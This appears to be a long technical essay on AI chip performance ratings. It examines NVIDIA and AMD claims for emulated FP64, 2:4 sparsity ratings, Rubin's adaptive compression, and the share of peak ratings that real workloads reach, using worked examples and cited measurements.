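These rates vary much less than the ratios between native ratings. NVIDIA removed almost all of the B300's FP64 circuits. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) measured emulation on that chip at up to 83 times the native speed, which would be roughly 100 trillion operations per second.

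| GPU | FP8 rating ÷ native FP64 rating | FP8 rating ÷ emulated FP64 rate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30 | – |
| Blackwell, rack version | 125 | 33 |
| B300 | about 3,500 | about 40 |
| Rubin | 530 | 88 |

The native ratio mostly reflects how much silicon NVIDIA chose to devote to FP64. If it measured the value of an FP64 operation, that value would have risen more than a hundredfold between the H100 and the B300, even though the arithmetic didn't change.

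An emulated FP64 rating isn't a peak rating in the usual sense, because it can't be calculated by multiplying a number of FP64 units by a clock rate. It depends on software, which can improve after the chip is sold. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that Ozaki II runs twice as fast as the original scheme on the same Blackwell system. Ozaki II reached 147 trillion FP64 operations per second on Blackwell and 175 trillion on Rubin. At the speed measured on Rubin, each FP64 operation takes 100 FP8 operations.

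### Why Rubin falls short of its ceiling

If an FP64 product takes 37 FP8 products, Rubin's FP64 ceiling should be 17,500 trillion ÷ 37, or 473 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's rating of 200 trillion is 42% of that.

Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, suspects the conversion step. Ordinary integer circuits have to turn every FP64 input into remainders before the matrix units can use it. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-adds but has only 2*n*² inputs, so conversion matters most when the matrices are small. He estimates that on Rubin, conversion is the bottleneck up to an *n* of about 1,200. NVIDIA's figure would make sense if it came from matrices of moderate size, and running the same test over a range of sizes would show whether conversion is the cause. Even very large matrices would reach only about half the ceiling,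 according to *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a companion paper, because the chip works through a large result in blocks and has to convert the same inputs again for different blocks.

Moving data also takes time. Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) found in *EmuGEMM* that existing programs lose the most time by repeatedly writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Their program keeps these results on the chip, and its INT8 multiplications ran at 83% of the peak rating on Hopper and 81% on Blackwell.

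The 42% figure is based on the assumption that NVIDIA uses FP8, but NVIDIA's November release uses a new Rubin format, TI16. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026) describes TI16 as a 12-bit integer running from −2,047 to 2,047. If the 200 trillion was also based on TI16, then 473 trillion is the wrong upper limit. Conversion could still be the bottleneck, because inputs must also be converted to TI16.

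Matsuoka's paper also shows how easily specialists pick up the wrong rating. Until July 2026 it gave Rubin's FP8 rating as about 4,000 trillion, which is the BF16 rating. With 37 products, that figure would have put the "ceiling" at 108 trillion, about half of what NVIDIA had already announced.

### NVIDIA and AMD on emulated FP64

The number of slices needed depends on the data. If the 56 in the worked example were 56.18, it would have four significant digits, like 4,732. But on the shared scale its last two digits would need a third slice, and the four products would become nine. Matrices that mix very large and very small numbers can need many more slices.

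NVIDIA says its library guarantees accuracy equal to or better than native FP64. The software checks the inputs, chooses the number of slices, and falls back to the native circuits if emulation would be unsafe or slower. Bayraktar describes a test designed to make emulation fail, in which the spread between large and small numbers grows step by step. Emulation with a fixed number of slices fails the test. With the checks on, the library switches to native FP64 in time and stays accurate, though the checks reduce speed by about 10%. After the switch, it runs at the native rate, which on Rubin is a sixth of the emulated rating.

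AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in supercomputer GPUs, is unconvinced. The Register interviewed both companies in January 2026, and TechBriefly (2026) retold its report. AMD's Nicholas Malaya doubted that good benchmark results would carry over to real physical simulations. He worried about departures from the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic and about ill-conditioned problems, where tiny input errors become large errors in the answer. He was also concerned about memory use, which he said roughly doubles. NVIDIA's Dan Ernst replied that "it's still FP64", just constructed differently in hardware.

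NVIDIA has the stronger argument on accuracy so far, because the checks target exactly the cases that worry Malaya. It has also tested real programs. In its quantum chemistry example, matrix multiplication on Rubin ran up to 5.5 times as fast as native FP64 and the whole calculation ran twice as fast, about what one would expect if matrix multiplication had taken 60% of the original running time. But NVIDIA chose these programs, and independent evidence would be worth more. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a study of when the method is safe and when the data make it slow.

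AMD's stronger argument is that much of scientific computing does not consist of matrix products. Malaya estimated that 60% to 70% of workloads would gain little or nothing, as Gülen (2026) reported. By November AMD was saying that Ozaki schemes suit fewer than 10%, according to Kampman (2026), in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*. Those two estimates are hard to reconcile, and AMD has a commercial interest in hardware FP64, since it rates its own MI430X chip at up to 288 trillion FP64 operations per second in hardware. But NVIDIA also seems to accept that some simulations need a different chip. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, describes a chip for work with scattered data, which NVIDIA announced in November for 2028. NVIDIA has not yet disclosed its FP64 rating.

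### Why vector work gains so little

Slicing is worthwhile in a matrix product because the chip slices each number once and then uses it many times. With 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, each input is used in 4,096 multiply-adds. In vector work, a number may be used only once or twice, so the chip would spend far longer slicing and reassembling than the native circuit would take to multiply. The pieces also wouldn't form the blocks that matrix units require.

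Ernst gave NVIDIA's usual answer, that memory bandwidth limits such programs anyway. That is true of Rubin but not of the B300 in Matsuoka's example, a stencil, which updates each point of a grid from its neighbours and needs about half an operation per byte of data. The B300 can read 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 4 trillion operations, but its FP64 circuits can do only 1.3 trillion. Rubin can read 22 trillion bytes per second, enough for 11 trillion operations, and its FP64 circuits can do 33 trillion. Matsuoka thinks careful programming could extend emulation to many such calculations, but he concedes that with today's conversion overhead some are better left to native FP64.

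### What an operation is worth

The number of low-precision operations needed to replace one high-precision operation also depends on how many digits the task needs. Quantum Espresso, a materials science program, ran 1.5 times as fast when NVIDIA emulated full FP64 accuracy and nearly three times as fast with 39 binary digits, and its results still agreed to 12 decimal digits. The replacement doesn't work in reverse. On Rubin, 88 FP8 operations can replace one FP64 operation in a matrix product, but one FP64 operation can't replace 88 FP8 operations in a task that needs only 8 bits.

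For a brain model, the kind of work matters as much as the precision. Adding up weighted inputs at synapses can be arranged as a matrix product, but solving each neuron's differential equations is mostly vector work, which emulation barely helps. Carlsmith's central estimate of the required rate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One Rubin GPU provides 17.5 times that rate for FP8 matrix multiplication, a fifth of it for matrix multiplication in emulated FP64, and a thirtieth of it for FP64 vector work.

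## What does a "with sparsity" rating count?

A sparse rating includes operations the chip never performs, unlike an emulated rating, which leaves out most of the operations a chip performs. On most NVIDIA chips, the sparse rating is exactly twice the dense one.

The chip can skip multiplications by zero when a network's weights follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Skipping them doesn't change the result, because they add nothing to the running sum.

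### One row of eight weights

Trained networks rarely have zeros in this pattern, so someone has to put them there. The simplest method is to set the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero, ignoring their signs. This is called pruning. Here is a row of eight weights, or two groups:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | −1 | 2 | −7 | 1 | 6 | −4 | −1 |
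| After pruning | 9 | 0 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Input | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying each original weight by its input and adding the products gives 24. The pruned row gives 27, so pruning introduces an error of 3.

The chip stores only the four surviving weights, 9, −7, 6 and −4, each with a 2-bit tag for its position in its group: 00 for first, 11 for fourth, 01 for second and 10 for third. The matrix unit uses the tags to pick the four matching inputs from the eight it receives. These are 2, 1, 4 and 2, so it calculates 9 × 2 − 7 × 1 + 6 × 4 − 4 × 2 = 27.

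Suppose the unit can do four multiply-adds per cycle, each counted as two operations:

| | Cycles | Multiply-adds performed | Operations performed per cycle | Operations counted in the rating, per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pruned row | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The circuit does eight operations per cycle whether or not the row is pruned. The pruned row takes half as long because it requires half as many operations, but the sparse rating still counts all eight multiply-adds. The H100's advertised BF16 rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second uses the same counting method, so it is double what the chip's circuits can perform.

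The hardware restricts where the zeros can go. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, explains that only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse, and that the groups of four must run in the direction in which the unit sums products. A group with three zeros takes as long as a group with two. A group with only one zero must have another weight set to zero.

Pruning half the weights also saves less than half the memory, because the remaining weights must be stored with their tags. Eight 8-bit weights take 64 bits, while the four left after pruning take 40 bits including their tags.

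### A petaflop on a desk

NVIDIA sells a small desktop computer, the DGX Spark, as a one-petaflop machine (1,000 trillion operations per second). That figure is a peak for FP4 with sparsity, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *1PFLOP*.

Some owners doubted NVIDIA's claim that the GB10 chip reaches about 1,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity, and one wrote a program to check. In the thread *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, this user reports about 511 trillion operations per second dense and 1,014 to 1,022 trillion sparse. Owners of other machines with the same chip ran the program at normal clock speeds and got 973 to 1,008 trillion sparse. The thread concludes that NVIDIA's claim holds up.

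The chip reaches a petaflop if you accept NVIDIA's way of counting. The test program repeats one matrix instruction on numbers that are already next to the arithmetic circuits. The dense instruction does 16 × 8 × 64 = 8,192 multiply-adds. The program counts the sparse instruction as 16 × 8 × 128 = 16,384, but half of those involve pruned weights, so the chip still performs only 8,192. Dividing each measured rate by the operations counted per instruction gives about 31 billion instructions per second in both cases. The chip was therefore doing about 511 trillion operations per second in the "petaflop" test too.

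The test shows that the sparse path runs at full speed, but not that a useful network can use it or that data can arrive fast enough to sustain that speed. When the same user multiplied realistic matrices read from memory, the best dense result was about 375 trillion operations per second.

### Where the footnote sits

NVIDIA introduced 2:4 sparsity with the A100 in 2020. Slides from an NVIDIA talk at the launch present it as a way to run trained networks faster and mention faster training only briefly, at the end. They also list inspirations for the idea, including that neurons in the brain "are not densely connected", but the hardware's rigid pattern otherwise has little in common with biology.

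*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper on the feature, lists the A100's dense and sparse ratings side by side, but for BF16 the H100's product page lists only the sparse rating. SemiAnalysis mocks this as the first rule of "Jensen math", after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The factor of two has not held for every chip since:

| GPU and format | Dense rating (trillion) | Sparse rating (trillion) | Sparse ÷ dense |
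|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 312 | 624 | 2 |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 1,979 | 2 |
| Blackwell, rack version, FP4 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra, rack version, FP4 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 1.33 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 50,000 | 1.43 |

*Vera Rubin*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article on the new chip (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), explains the drop at Blackwell Ultra. Programmers had mostly ignored sparsity, so NVIDIA raised only the dense rating.

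NVIDIA's Rubin page has two FP4 rows, "NVFP4 Inference" (running a trained network) and "NVFP4 Training". The first has a footnote reading "Sparse specification", and the second has one reading "Dense specification". Without sparsity, inference has the same peak as training, 35,000 trillion, but a reader who misses the footnotes could easily conclude that Rubin has different speeds for the two.

In a table in its engineering blog, NVIDIA compares Rubin's 50,000 with Blackwell's dense rating of 10,000. The notes describe the 50,000 as "Transformer Engine compute" and don't use the word "sparse". This comparison produces the fivefold gain that NVIDIA advertises in *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same two numbers when Rubin launched. The gain is 3.5-fold if both ratings are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse.

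The convention can also make progress look smaller than it is. For BF16, Rubin's page gives only a dense rating, 4,000 trillion, while the H100's page gives the sparse one, 1,979 trillion. Someone comparing the two would conclude that the rating had doubled, when the dense rating has quadrupled.

### Accuracy after pruning

The sparse rating is only useful if a network still works with half its weights removed. NVIDIA's recipe is to train the network normally, prune it, and train it again with the zeros fixed in place. Mishra and colleagues found that networks for a range of tasks regained their original accuracy this way. PyTorch, which develops the most widely used software for neural networks, summarises their result more cautiously, as recovery "for most vision models".

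Large language models have proved harder to prune, mainly because retraining them is expensive. Without retraining, pruning can severely reduce their accuracy. Qin pruned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and ran it in FP8. Its score on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 55% to 3%.

Retraining can undo this. Another group had already made Sparse-Llama, a 2:4 version of the same model, and retrained it on 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored 63% in Qin's test, at least as good as the original. Qin's own version, retrained on 1 billion tokens, reached only 31%, although it predicted text about as well as Sparse-Llama. Researchers often judge pruned models by how well they predict text, so some published results may make these models look better than they are.

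Larger models seem to tolerate pruning better. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, pruned two models, with 32 and 36 billion weights, without retraining. They pruned only the layers that hold most of the weights, and adjusted the remaining weights to compensate. Qwen3-32B's average over four difficult tests fell from 71.7 to 60.3, with the largest loss in programming. When they pruned only half of each weight matrix and chose that half carefully, the average was 70.8.

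The FP4 version is worse because weights must be kept or dropped in pairs. NVIDIA's *cuSPARSELt Data Types* describes a "paired 4:8" pattern, which keeps two of the four neighbouring pairs in each group of eight weights. A large weight may therefore be dropped along with a small neighbour, or the small one kept along with the large one. Qin found that one-off pruning to pairs did far more harm than ordinary 2:4 pruning. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, the model scored 13% on the maths problems, against 46% for the dense FP4 model. Longer retraining might well close the gap, but when Qin wrote in October 2026, nobody had yet published a general-purpose language model retrained for this pattern, to which Blackwell's highest rating applies.

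### Lower precision is usually the better bargain

The H100's sparse BF16 and dense FP8 ratings are the same. Someone who wants to double the speed of a BF16 model can therefore prune half the weights or halve the number of bits, but can't use the ratings to choose between them.

In Qin's measurements on an H100, the main matrix multiplications ran only 74% as fast in sparse BF16 as in dense FP8. Sparse BF16 was also slower on the study's two other GPUs, and its errors were five to sixteen times as large.

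The errors are larger because precision can't restore a deleted weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, deleting the two smallest in each group of four gives an error of 36%, measured as the size of the deleted part relative to the whole, whether the remaining weights have 8 bits or 16. With 8 bits, the remaining weights and their tags take as much memory as a dense format with 5 bits per weight, and rounding every weight to 5 bits gives an error of only 5.5%. Each bit removed from a dense format roughly doubles its error, so pruning becomes competitive only below 3 bits, and no dense matrix unit works at such low precision.

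Sparsity makes more sense once a chip has no lower precision to offer, as with FP8 on the H100. Then the choice is between FP8 with and without it. The gains below compare sparse with dense at the same precision:

| What was timed | Sparse speed ÷ dense speed |
|---|---|
| One instruction repeated, DGX Spark, FP4 | 2.0 |
| Matrix multiplications, PyTorch's figure | up to 1.6 |
| Main layers of a language model, L40S, FP8 | 1.65 |
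| The same, H100, FP8 | 1.42 |
| The same, RTX PRO 6000, FP8 | 1.33 |
| The same, RTX PRO 6000, FP4 | 1.40 |
| Whole model reading prompts, H100, FP8 | 1.27 |
| Whole model writing 64 answers at once, H100, FP8 | 1.16 |
| Whole model reading prompts, H100, BF16 | 0.98 |

The rows from the third onwards are Qin's. The gain shrinks as the test gets closer to real use because a language model also does work that sparsity doesn't speed up. In the BF16 test, the pruned model was slightly slower than the original. Qin attributes this to the serving software, since NVIDIA's own library did better on the same GPU.

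The speedup from sparsity also depends on the size of the multiplication. Mishra and colleagues came close to a factor of two only on large matrices. Lee and colleagues saw the same on a B200, where small sparse multiplications could be slower than dense ones. Their partly pruned models generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as the originals.

vLLM and LLM Compressor, two of the main free programs for running and shrinking language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because so few people relied on it. SemiAnalysis says that "no one uses" it, which is a slight exaggeration, since Sparse-Llama exists and a 27% gain is worth having for a company with thousands of GPUs.

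### Rubin's adaptive compression

To reach their "with sparsity" ratings, NVIDIA's chips before Rubin needed zeros among a network's weights, which are set during training. Rubin can also make zeros among the activations, the numbers the network calculates as it runs.

NVIDIA's first descriptions were vague. Its engineering blog attributed the 50,000 trillion figure to "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression" that preserves accuracy. Chu and colleagues took this to mean that the chip finds and removes zeros already in the data, without changing any other value. On that reading, the speed would depend on how many zeros the data contained.

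Later accounts describe a method closer to the old one. In July 2026, NVIDIA explained how it works in attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier word matters to the current one. First, a matrix multiplication gives each earlier word a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and a second matrix multiplication uses the shares to take a weighted average.

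Rubin does the first multiplication densely, then puts the scores into 2:4 form by keeping two of every four. Only those two go through softmax and the second multiplication. For scores of 5, 1, 4 and −2, softmax would normally give shares of 72.1%, 1.3%, 26.5% and 0.1%. If the chip drops the 1 and the −2, the other two get 73.1% and 26.9%, which is hardly different. With four equal scores, though, each word should get 25%, and dropping two would discard half of the information.

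The chip therefore discards some values that aren't zero. "Adaptive compression" and "sparse specification" appear to be two names for the same feature. The compression is adaptive in that the chip chooses which values to keep for each new input, so nobody has to retrain the model.

According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA said at the Hot Chips conference in August that the method also covers the other large layers of a language model, where it skips values near zero. It uses a 2:4 format that NVIDIA calls more general than its earlier FP4 sparsity. Users have to switch it on, and NVIDIA says most models need no changes.

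It is less clear why the gain is 1.43. Ibarra and colleagues write that sparse multiplications on Rubin run at twice the dense rate, which would make the rating 70,000 trillion. NVIDIA gives no formula for the 50,000. It may be an average over a mix of operations. If 60% of them ran at double speed and the rest at normal speed, the work would take 70% of the time, and 35,000 ÷ 0.7 is 50,000. The figure may also be left over from an earlier plan, since SemiAnalysis once listed Rubin's dense rating as 33,300 trillion, and 50,000 is about one and a half times that. Either way, it doesn't come from multiplying units, operations per cycle and clock rate in the usual way, so it isn't a peak rating in the same sense as the 35,000.

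There is little evidence on how sparsity affects accuracy. At Hot Chips, NVIDIA showed test scores with sparsity on that were close to the dense ones, and two nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". Qin tested sparsity independently on older GPUs, keeping the top two of every four attention scores in two 8-billion-weight models. Compared with storing the scores at lower precision, this often helped the models find facts in long texts, but it never significantly improved their maths. Choosing and packing the kept scores in software also slowed the multiplication to about half its dense speed. Rubin has circuits for that step, so the method could work much better there.

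Independent tests will be needed to establish whether it does. The first published results from a Rubin rack, by the cloud company CoreWeave, don't appear to use sparsity, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers are sceptical, and think it "very possible" that the 50,000 is pure marketing.

### AMD and Google

AMD's GPUs and Meta's in-house AI chips also support 2:4 sparsity, as Lee and colleagues note. AMD usually prints both dense and sparse ratings. Its MI300X, for example, is rated at 1,307 trillion FP16 operations per second without sparsity and 2,615 trillion with it. On the newer MI355X, AMD left sparsity support out of the block-scaled 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats to save silicon, according to Chu and colleagues, so the ratings in those formats are dense.

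Google's TPU ratings are dense. The TPU v5e has four matrix units, each with 128 × 128 multiply-add circuits, running at 1.5 GHz. That comes to 197 trillion operations per second, which matches the published BF16 rating, so the rating doesn't count skipped operations. The SparseCore unit in TPUs looks up entries in large tables and is unrelated to 2:4 sparsity.

### Is it fair to count skipped operations?

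For someone who already has a network in 2:4 form, the sparse rating is a fair guide to how a chip with the feature compares with one without it. A chip without the feature would multiply by all the zeros in the pruned matrix, and its dense rating would count every one of those multiplications. It would need twice as many multipliers to finish as quickly as a chip that skips the zeros.

Few people have a network with the sparsity the rating assumes, and the rating doesn't show what it takes to get one. The buyer of an H100 rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second would have to prune a model and retrain it on billions of tokens, and could then expect a speedup closer to 25% than to 100%. Rubin may remove the need for retraining, which would make its sparse rating easier to defend than those of older chips.

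Even when pruning works perfectly, a sparse rating counts operations that the chip skips. If the pruned network does the job as well as the original, the job needed only half the operations, so it would be more accurate to say that the chip runs at its dense rate on a smaller task. When someone divides the operations a task requires by the operations a chip can supply, using the smaller count for the task and the sparse rating for the chip counts the same saving twice.

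## How much of a peak rating does real work reach?

No chip sustains even its dense rating for long. Under full load, it slows its clock to stay within its power limit. Its arithmetic units often wait for data from memory and, in a large system, from other chips. Training jobs on the H100 often sustain about a quarter of the dense rating, and a chip generating text for a single user can sustain less than 1%.

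### Power and the clock

Circuits use energy mainly when their wires switch between 0 and 1, so a chip draws far more power when all its matrix units are busy than when most are idle. When the power reaches a set limit, the chip's firmware lowers the clock rate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reports that an H100 multiplying 16,384-by-16,384 matrices in BF16 averaged 1.352 GHz, while its peak rating assumes 1.83 GHz. At the lower clock rate, 528 matrix units doing 1,024 operations each per cycle can reach at most 528 × 1,024 × 1.352 billion ≈ 731 trillion operations per second, or 74% of the rating, even if they are never idle.

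The numbers in the matrices also affect the speed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, on a card with a 350-watt limit. The chip passed 95% of its peak when every number was zero, because multiplying zeros switches very few wires. With other numbers, its power draw came close to the limit and the clock slowed down. The blog post *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* describes a program that appeared to multiply matrices 10% faster than NVIDIA's own library, at 288 trillion operations per second instead of 258 trillion, but the difference came from the test data.

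Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, repeated single matrix instructions on AMD's MI300A, using numbers that were already next to the arithmetic circuits. The chip reached 84% of its rating in FP16 and 81% in FP8. After they corrected for the measured clock rate, the results matched AMD's ratings to within 0.02%, so the slower clock explains the shortfall.

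People who model a program's speed usually assume a fixed clock rate, as Scrbak points out in slides on power management. The error this causes varies by chip. According to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), the H100 gets close to its 700-watt limit even when its matrix units are only moderately busy, while Intel's Gaudi 2 stays below its 600-watt limit.

Complete matrix multiplications fall further short of the peak rating, because the software has to divide the matrices into blocks and move them around the chip. On the MI300A, they reached 58% of the FP16 rating. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which the related MI300X reached about 620 trillion BF16 operations per second, compared with a rating of 1,307 trillion. The survey attributes the shortfall to AMD's software, though the power limit probably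 accounts for part of it.

*Posts by Evan Masters* describes two figures that AMD now measures besides the peak. "Max-achievable FLOPs" is the best sustained rate over a range of matrix sizes. "Typical attained FLOPs" is the rate over a fixed set of multiplications that AMD chose before testing. The second is more useful to most buyers, since few programs allow a free choice of matrix size.

### The roofline rule

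A chip can't multiply numbers faster than they arrive. The roofline rule turns this into a formula:

attainable rate = min(peak rating, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move to or from its main memory per second. "Operations per byte" is the number of operations the program does for each byte it moves.

AMD's *Hierarchical Roofline ENCCS22* (2022) gives the example of adding a constant to every number in a list. In FP32, each addition requires the chip to read four bytes and write four, so the program does one operation per eight bytes. NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 trillion bytes per second. (An earlier NVIDIA article gave a figure of up to 22 trillion.) Rubin could therefore do 19.2 ÷ 8 = 2.4 trillion of these additions per second, less than 2% of its FP32 rating.

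Dividing a rating by the bandwidth shows how many operations per byte a program needs before the arithmetic units become the limit:

| Rubin format | Dense rating (trillion) | Operations needed per byte | Operations needed per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, vector | 33 | 1.7 | 14 |
| FP32, vector | 130 | 6.8 | 27 |
| TF32, matrix | 2,000 | 104 | 417 |
| BF16, matrix | 4,000 | 208 | 417 |
| FP8, matrix | 17,500 | 911 | 911 |
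| FP4, matrix | 35,000 | 1,823 | 911 |

The requirement is about a thousand times higher in FP4 than in FP64. Part of the difference is because an FP64 number takes up 16 times as much memory as an FP4 number (ignoring FP4's scale factors). The last column corrects for this, and the requirement is still 66 times higher.

Large matrix multiplications can do enough operations per byte that memory bandwidth doesn't limit them. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations, while the inputs and the result contain only 3*n*² numbers. In BF16 these numbers take up 6*n*² bytes, so the program does *n*/3 operations per byte if it moves each number only once. On Rubin, the matrices must be at least 625 wide to avoid the bandwidth limit. With FP4 inputs, including their scales, and a BF16 result, the minimum width is about 2,850.

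Like Rubin, AMD's MI455X must do many operations per byte it reads from memory to reach its peak rating. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* gives an FP4 rating of 40,260 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 23.3 trillion bytes per second, or about 1,730 operations per byte. This requirement has risen because chipmakers have found it easier to add arithmetic than bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that FP32 ratings had doubled every 2.3 years since 2010, and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Over ten years, those rates would make ratings 20 times higher and bandwidth 5.4 times higher, before counting any gain from narrower formats.

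### Writing text one token at a time

A language model has to finish each token before it can start the next. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight in just one multiply-add, which counts as two operations.

In FP4, a weight and its share of the scales take up 4.5 bits, or 0.5625 bytes. That gives 2 ÷ 0.5625 ≈ 3.6 operations per byte, but Rubin needs 1,823 to reach its FP4 rating. At 19.2 trillion bytes per second, it can therefore do about 68 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of that rating. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 39 billion bytes, so a single Rubin could generate at most about 490 tokens per second for one user, however fast its matrix units were.

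Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads a weight once and uses it for everyone's next token. On Rubin, about 510 users would be enough to make the weights stop being the bottleneck in FP4, compared with about 210 in BF16. But the chip also keeps a record of each user's earlier text, called the KV cache, and has to read it for every new token. Users don't share this record, so adding more of them doesn't spread its cost. (Reading a prompt is much more efficient, because the model can process all of its tokens together.)

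SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* includes a comparison of both chips running the language model GLM-5 in FP8, at 80 tokens per second for each user. The B200 produced 1.22 times as much output per dollar as the H200 and costs 1.38 times as much per hour, so it was about 1.68 times as fast. That almost exactly matches the increase in memory bandwidth, which is 1.67 times as high, and is well below the increase in FP8 rating, which is 2.27 times as high.

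Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran Llama-3-70B in BF16 on eight B200s and got about 11,000 tokens per second. At two operations per weight, each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chips performed about 1,540 trillion operations per second. That is roughly 9% of their combined dense rating of 18,000 trillion. The share may be somewhat higher, because this estimate omits any prompt processing not reflected in the token count.

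A brain model could have the same trouble, because in Carlsmith's estimate each synapse receives at most about one spike per second.

### Idle time within and between chips

Chips can also be idle when neither power nor memory limits them. The B200 and B300 have the same BF16 rating, but when Zand and colleagues ran ConvNeXt-Base, an image-recognition network, eight B200s processed 52,900 images per second and eight B300s only 9,400. The B300s drew just 36% of their maximum power, which suggests that they spent most of their time waiting. They weren't waiting for images, which were already in GPU memory. ConvNeXt-Base consists of many small operations, and Zand and colleagues couldn't tell whether the main processor was slow to launch them or NVIDIA's software wasn't yet well tuned for the new chip. On ViT-Large, which consists of a few large matrix multiplications, the B300s drew 95% of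 their maximum power and were 21% faster than the B200s.

Training a large model adds communication between chips. Each chip works on part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must repeatedly exchange results before continuing. The links between them are much slower than memory. Rubin has 19.2 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth but only 0.45 trillion of network bandwidth for traffic that leaves the rack. To keep its matrix units busy in FP8, it would need to do about 39,000 operations for every byte it exchanges over that network. Engineers try to overlap communication with calculation, but they can rarely overlap all of it.

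The usual measure of the combined losses is model FLOPs utilization, the rate at which chips perform the operations a model's training requires, divided by their peak rating. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by NVIDIA engineers, reports it for 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs and averaged 25% of the dense BF16 rating, or about 250 trillion operations per second per chip. Across a larger group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, the average was about 20%. The engineers consider 35% to 50% healthy.

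Utilization didn't consistently fall as jobs got larger. Jobs on 64 GPUs averaged 24%, those on 1,024 averaged 35%, and those on 5,888 averaged 14%. Mistakes and tuning also affect utilization a great deal. In one job on 256 H100s, someone had left on a debugging option that made the chips run extra checks whenever they exchanged data, and turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, report a median improvement of about 35% from tuning ten workloads on B200 and GB300 systems. They work for Lambda, a cloud company that benefits from such results, but a gain of that size is plausible.

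Reported utilization can also be wrong. One 288-GPU job appeared to be among NVIDIA's best at 54%, but engineers found 26% when they checked the chips' hardware counters. The training software had overestimated the operations the model required, and correcting the count lowered the reported utilization to 18%.

### Do narrow formats fall further short?

If every format reached the same share of its peak, the losses described so far would lower all of a chip's ratings equally, and the choice between formats would matter as much as before. In fact narrow formats tend to reach a smaller share, particularly in complete workloads:

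| Workload | Change of format | Increase in rating | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications, GB200 | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.84 |
| The same | BF16 to FP4 | 4 | 3.43 |
| Large matrix multiplications, MI300A | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.83 |
| Training Llama3-70B, 1,856 B200s | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.22–1.28 |
| Running Llama-3-70B, eight B200s | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | just under 1 |
| One layer of a language model, MI300A | FP16 to FP8 | 2 | 0.86 |

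For matrix multiplication alone, the extra loss is modest. The share of the peak reached is about 8% lower in FP8 than in BF16, and 14% lower in FP4. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* gives similar results for one model's matrix multiplications, with speedups over BF16 of 1.83 times in FP8 and 3.48 times in FP4, excluding the time needed to convert the numbers. Some of the loss comes from the scale factors. On the GB200, a typical block of FP4 work needs four times as many groups of scale factors as a block of FP8 work.

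The share of peak reached doesn't fall steadily as number formats get narrower. On the MI300A it was 57% in FP64, 77% in FP32, 60% in BF16 and 55% in FP8. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler found a clearer difference between wide and narrow formats on three Blackwell GPUs. Native FP64 multiplication reached at least three quarters of its peak, while FP8 and FP4 generally reached at least half. The exception was FP4 on the B300, which stayed below a third until a newer software library raised it to about 50%. Software for new formats is immature at first, so part of their disadvantage is probably temporary.

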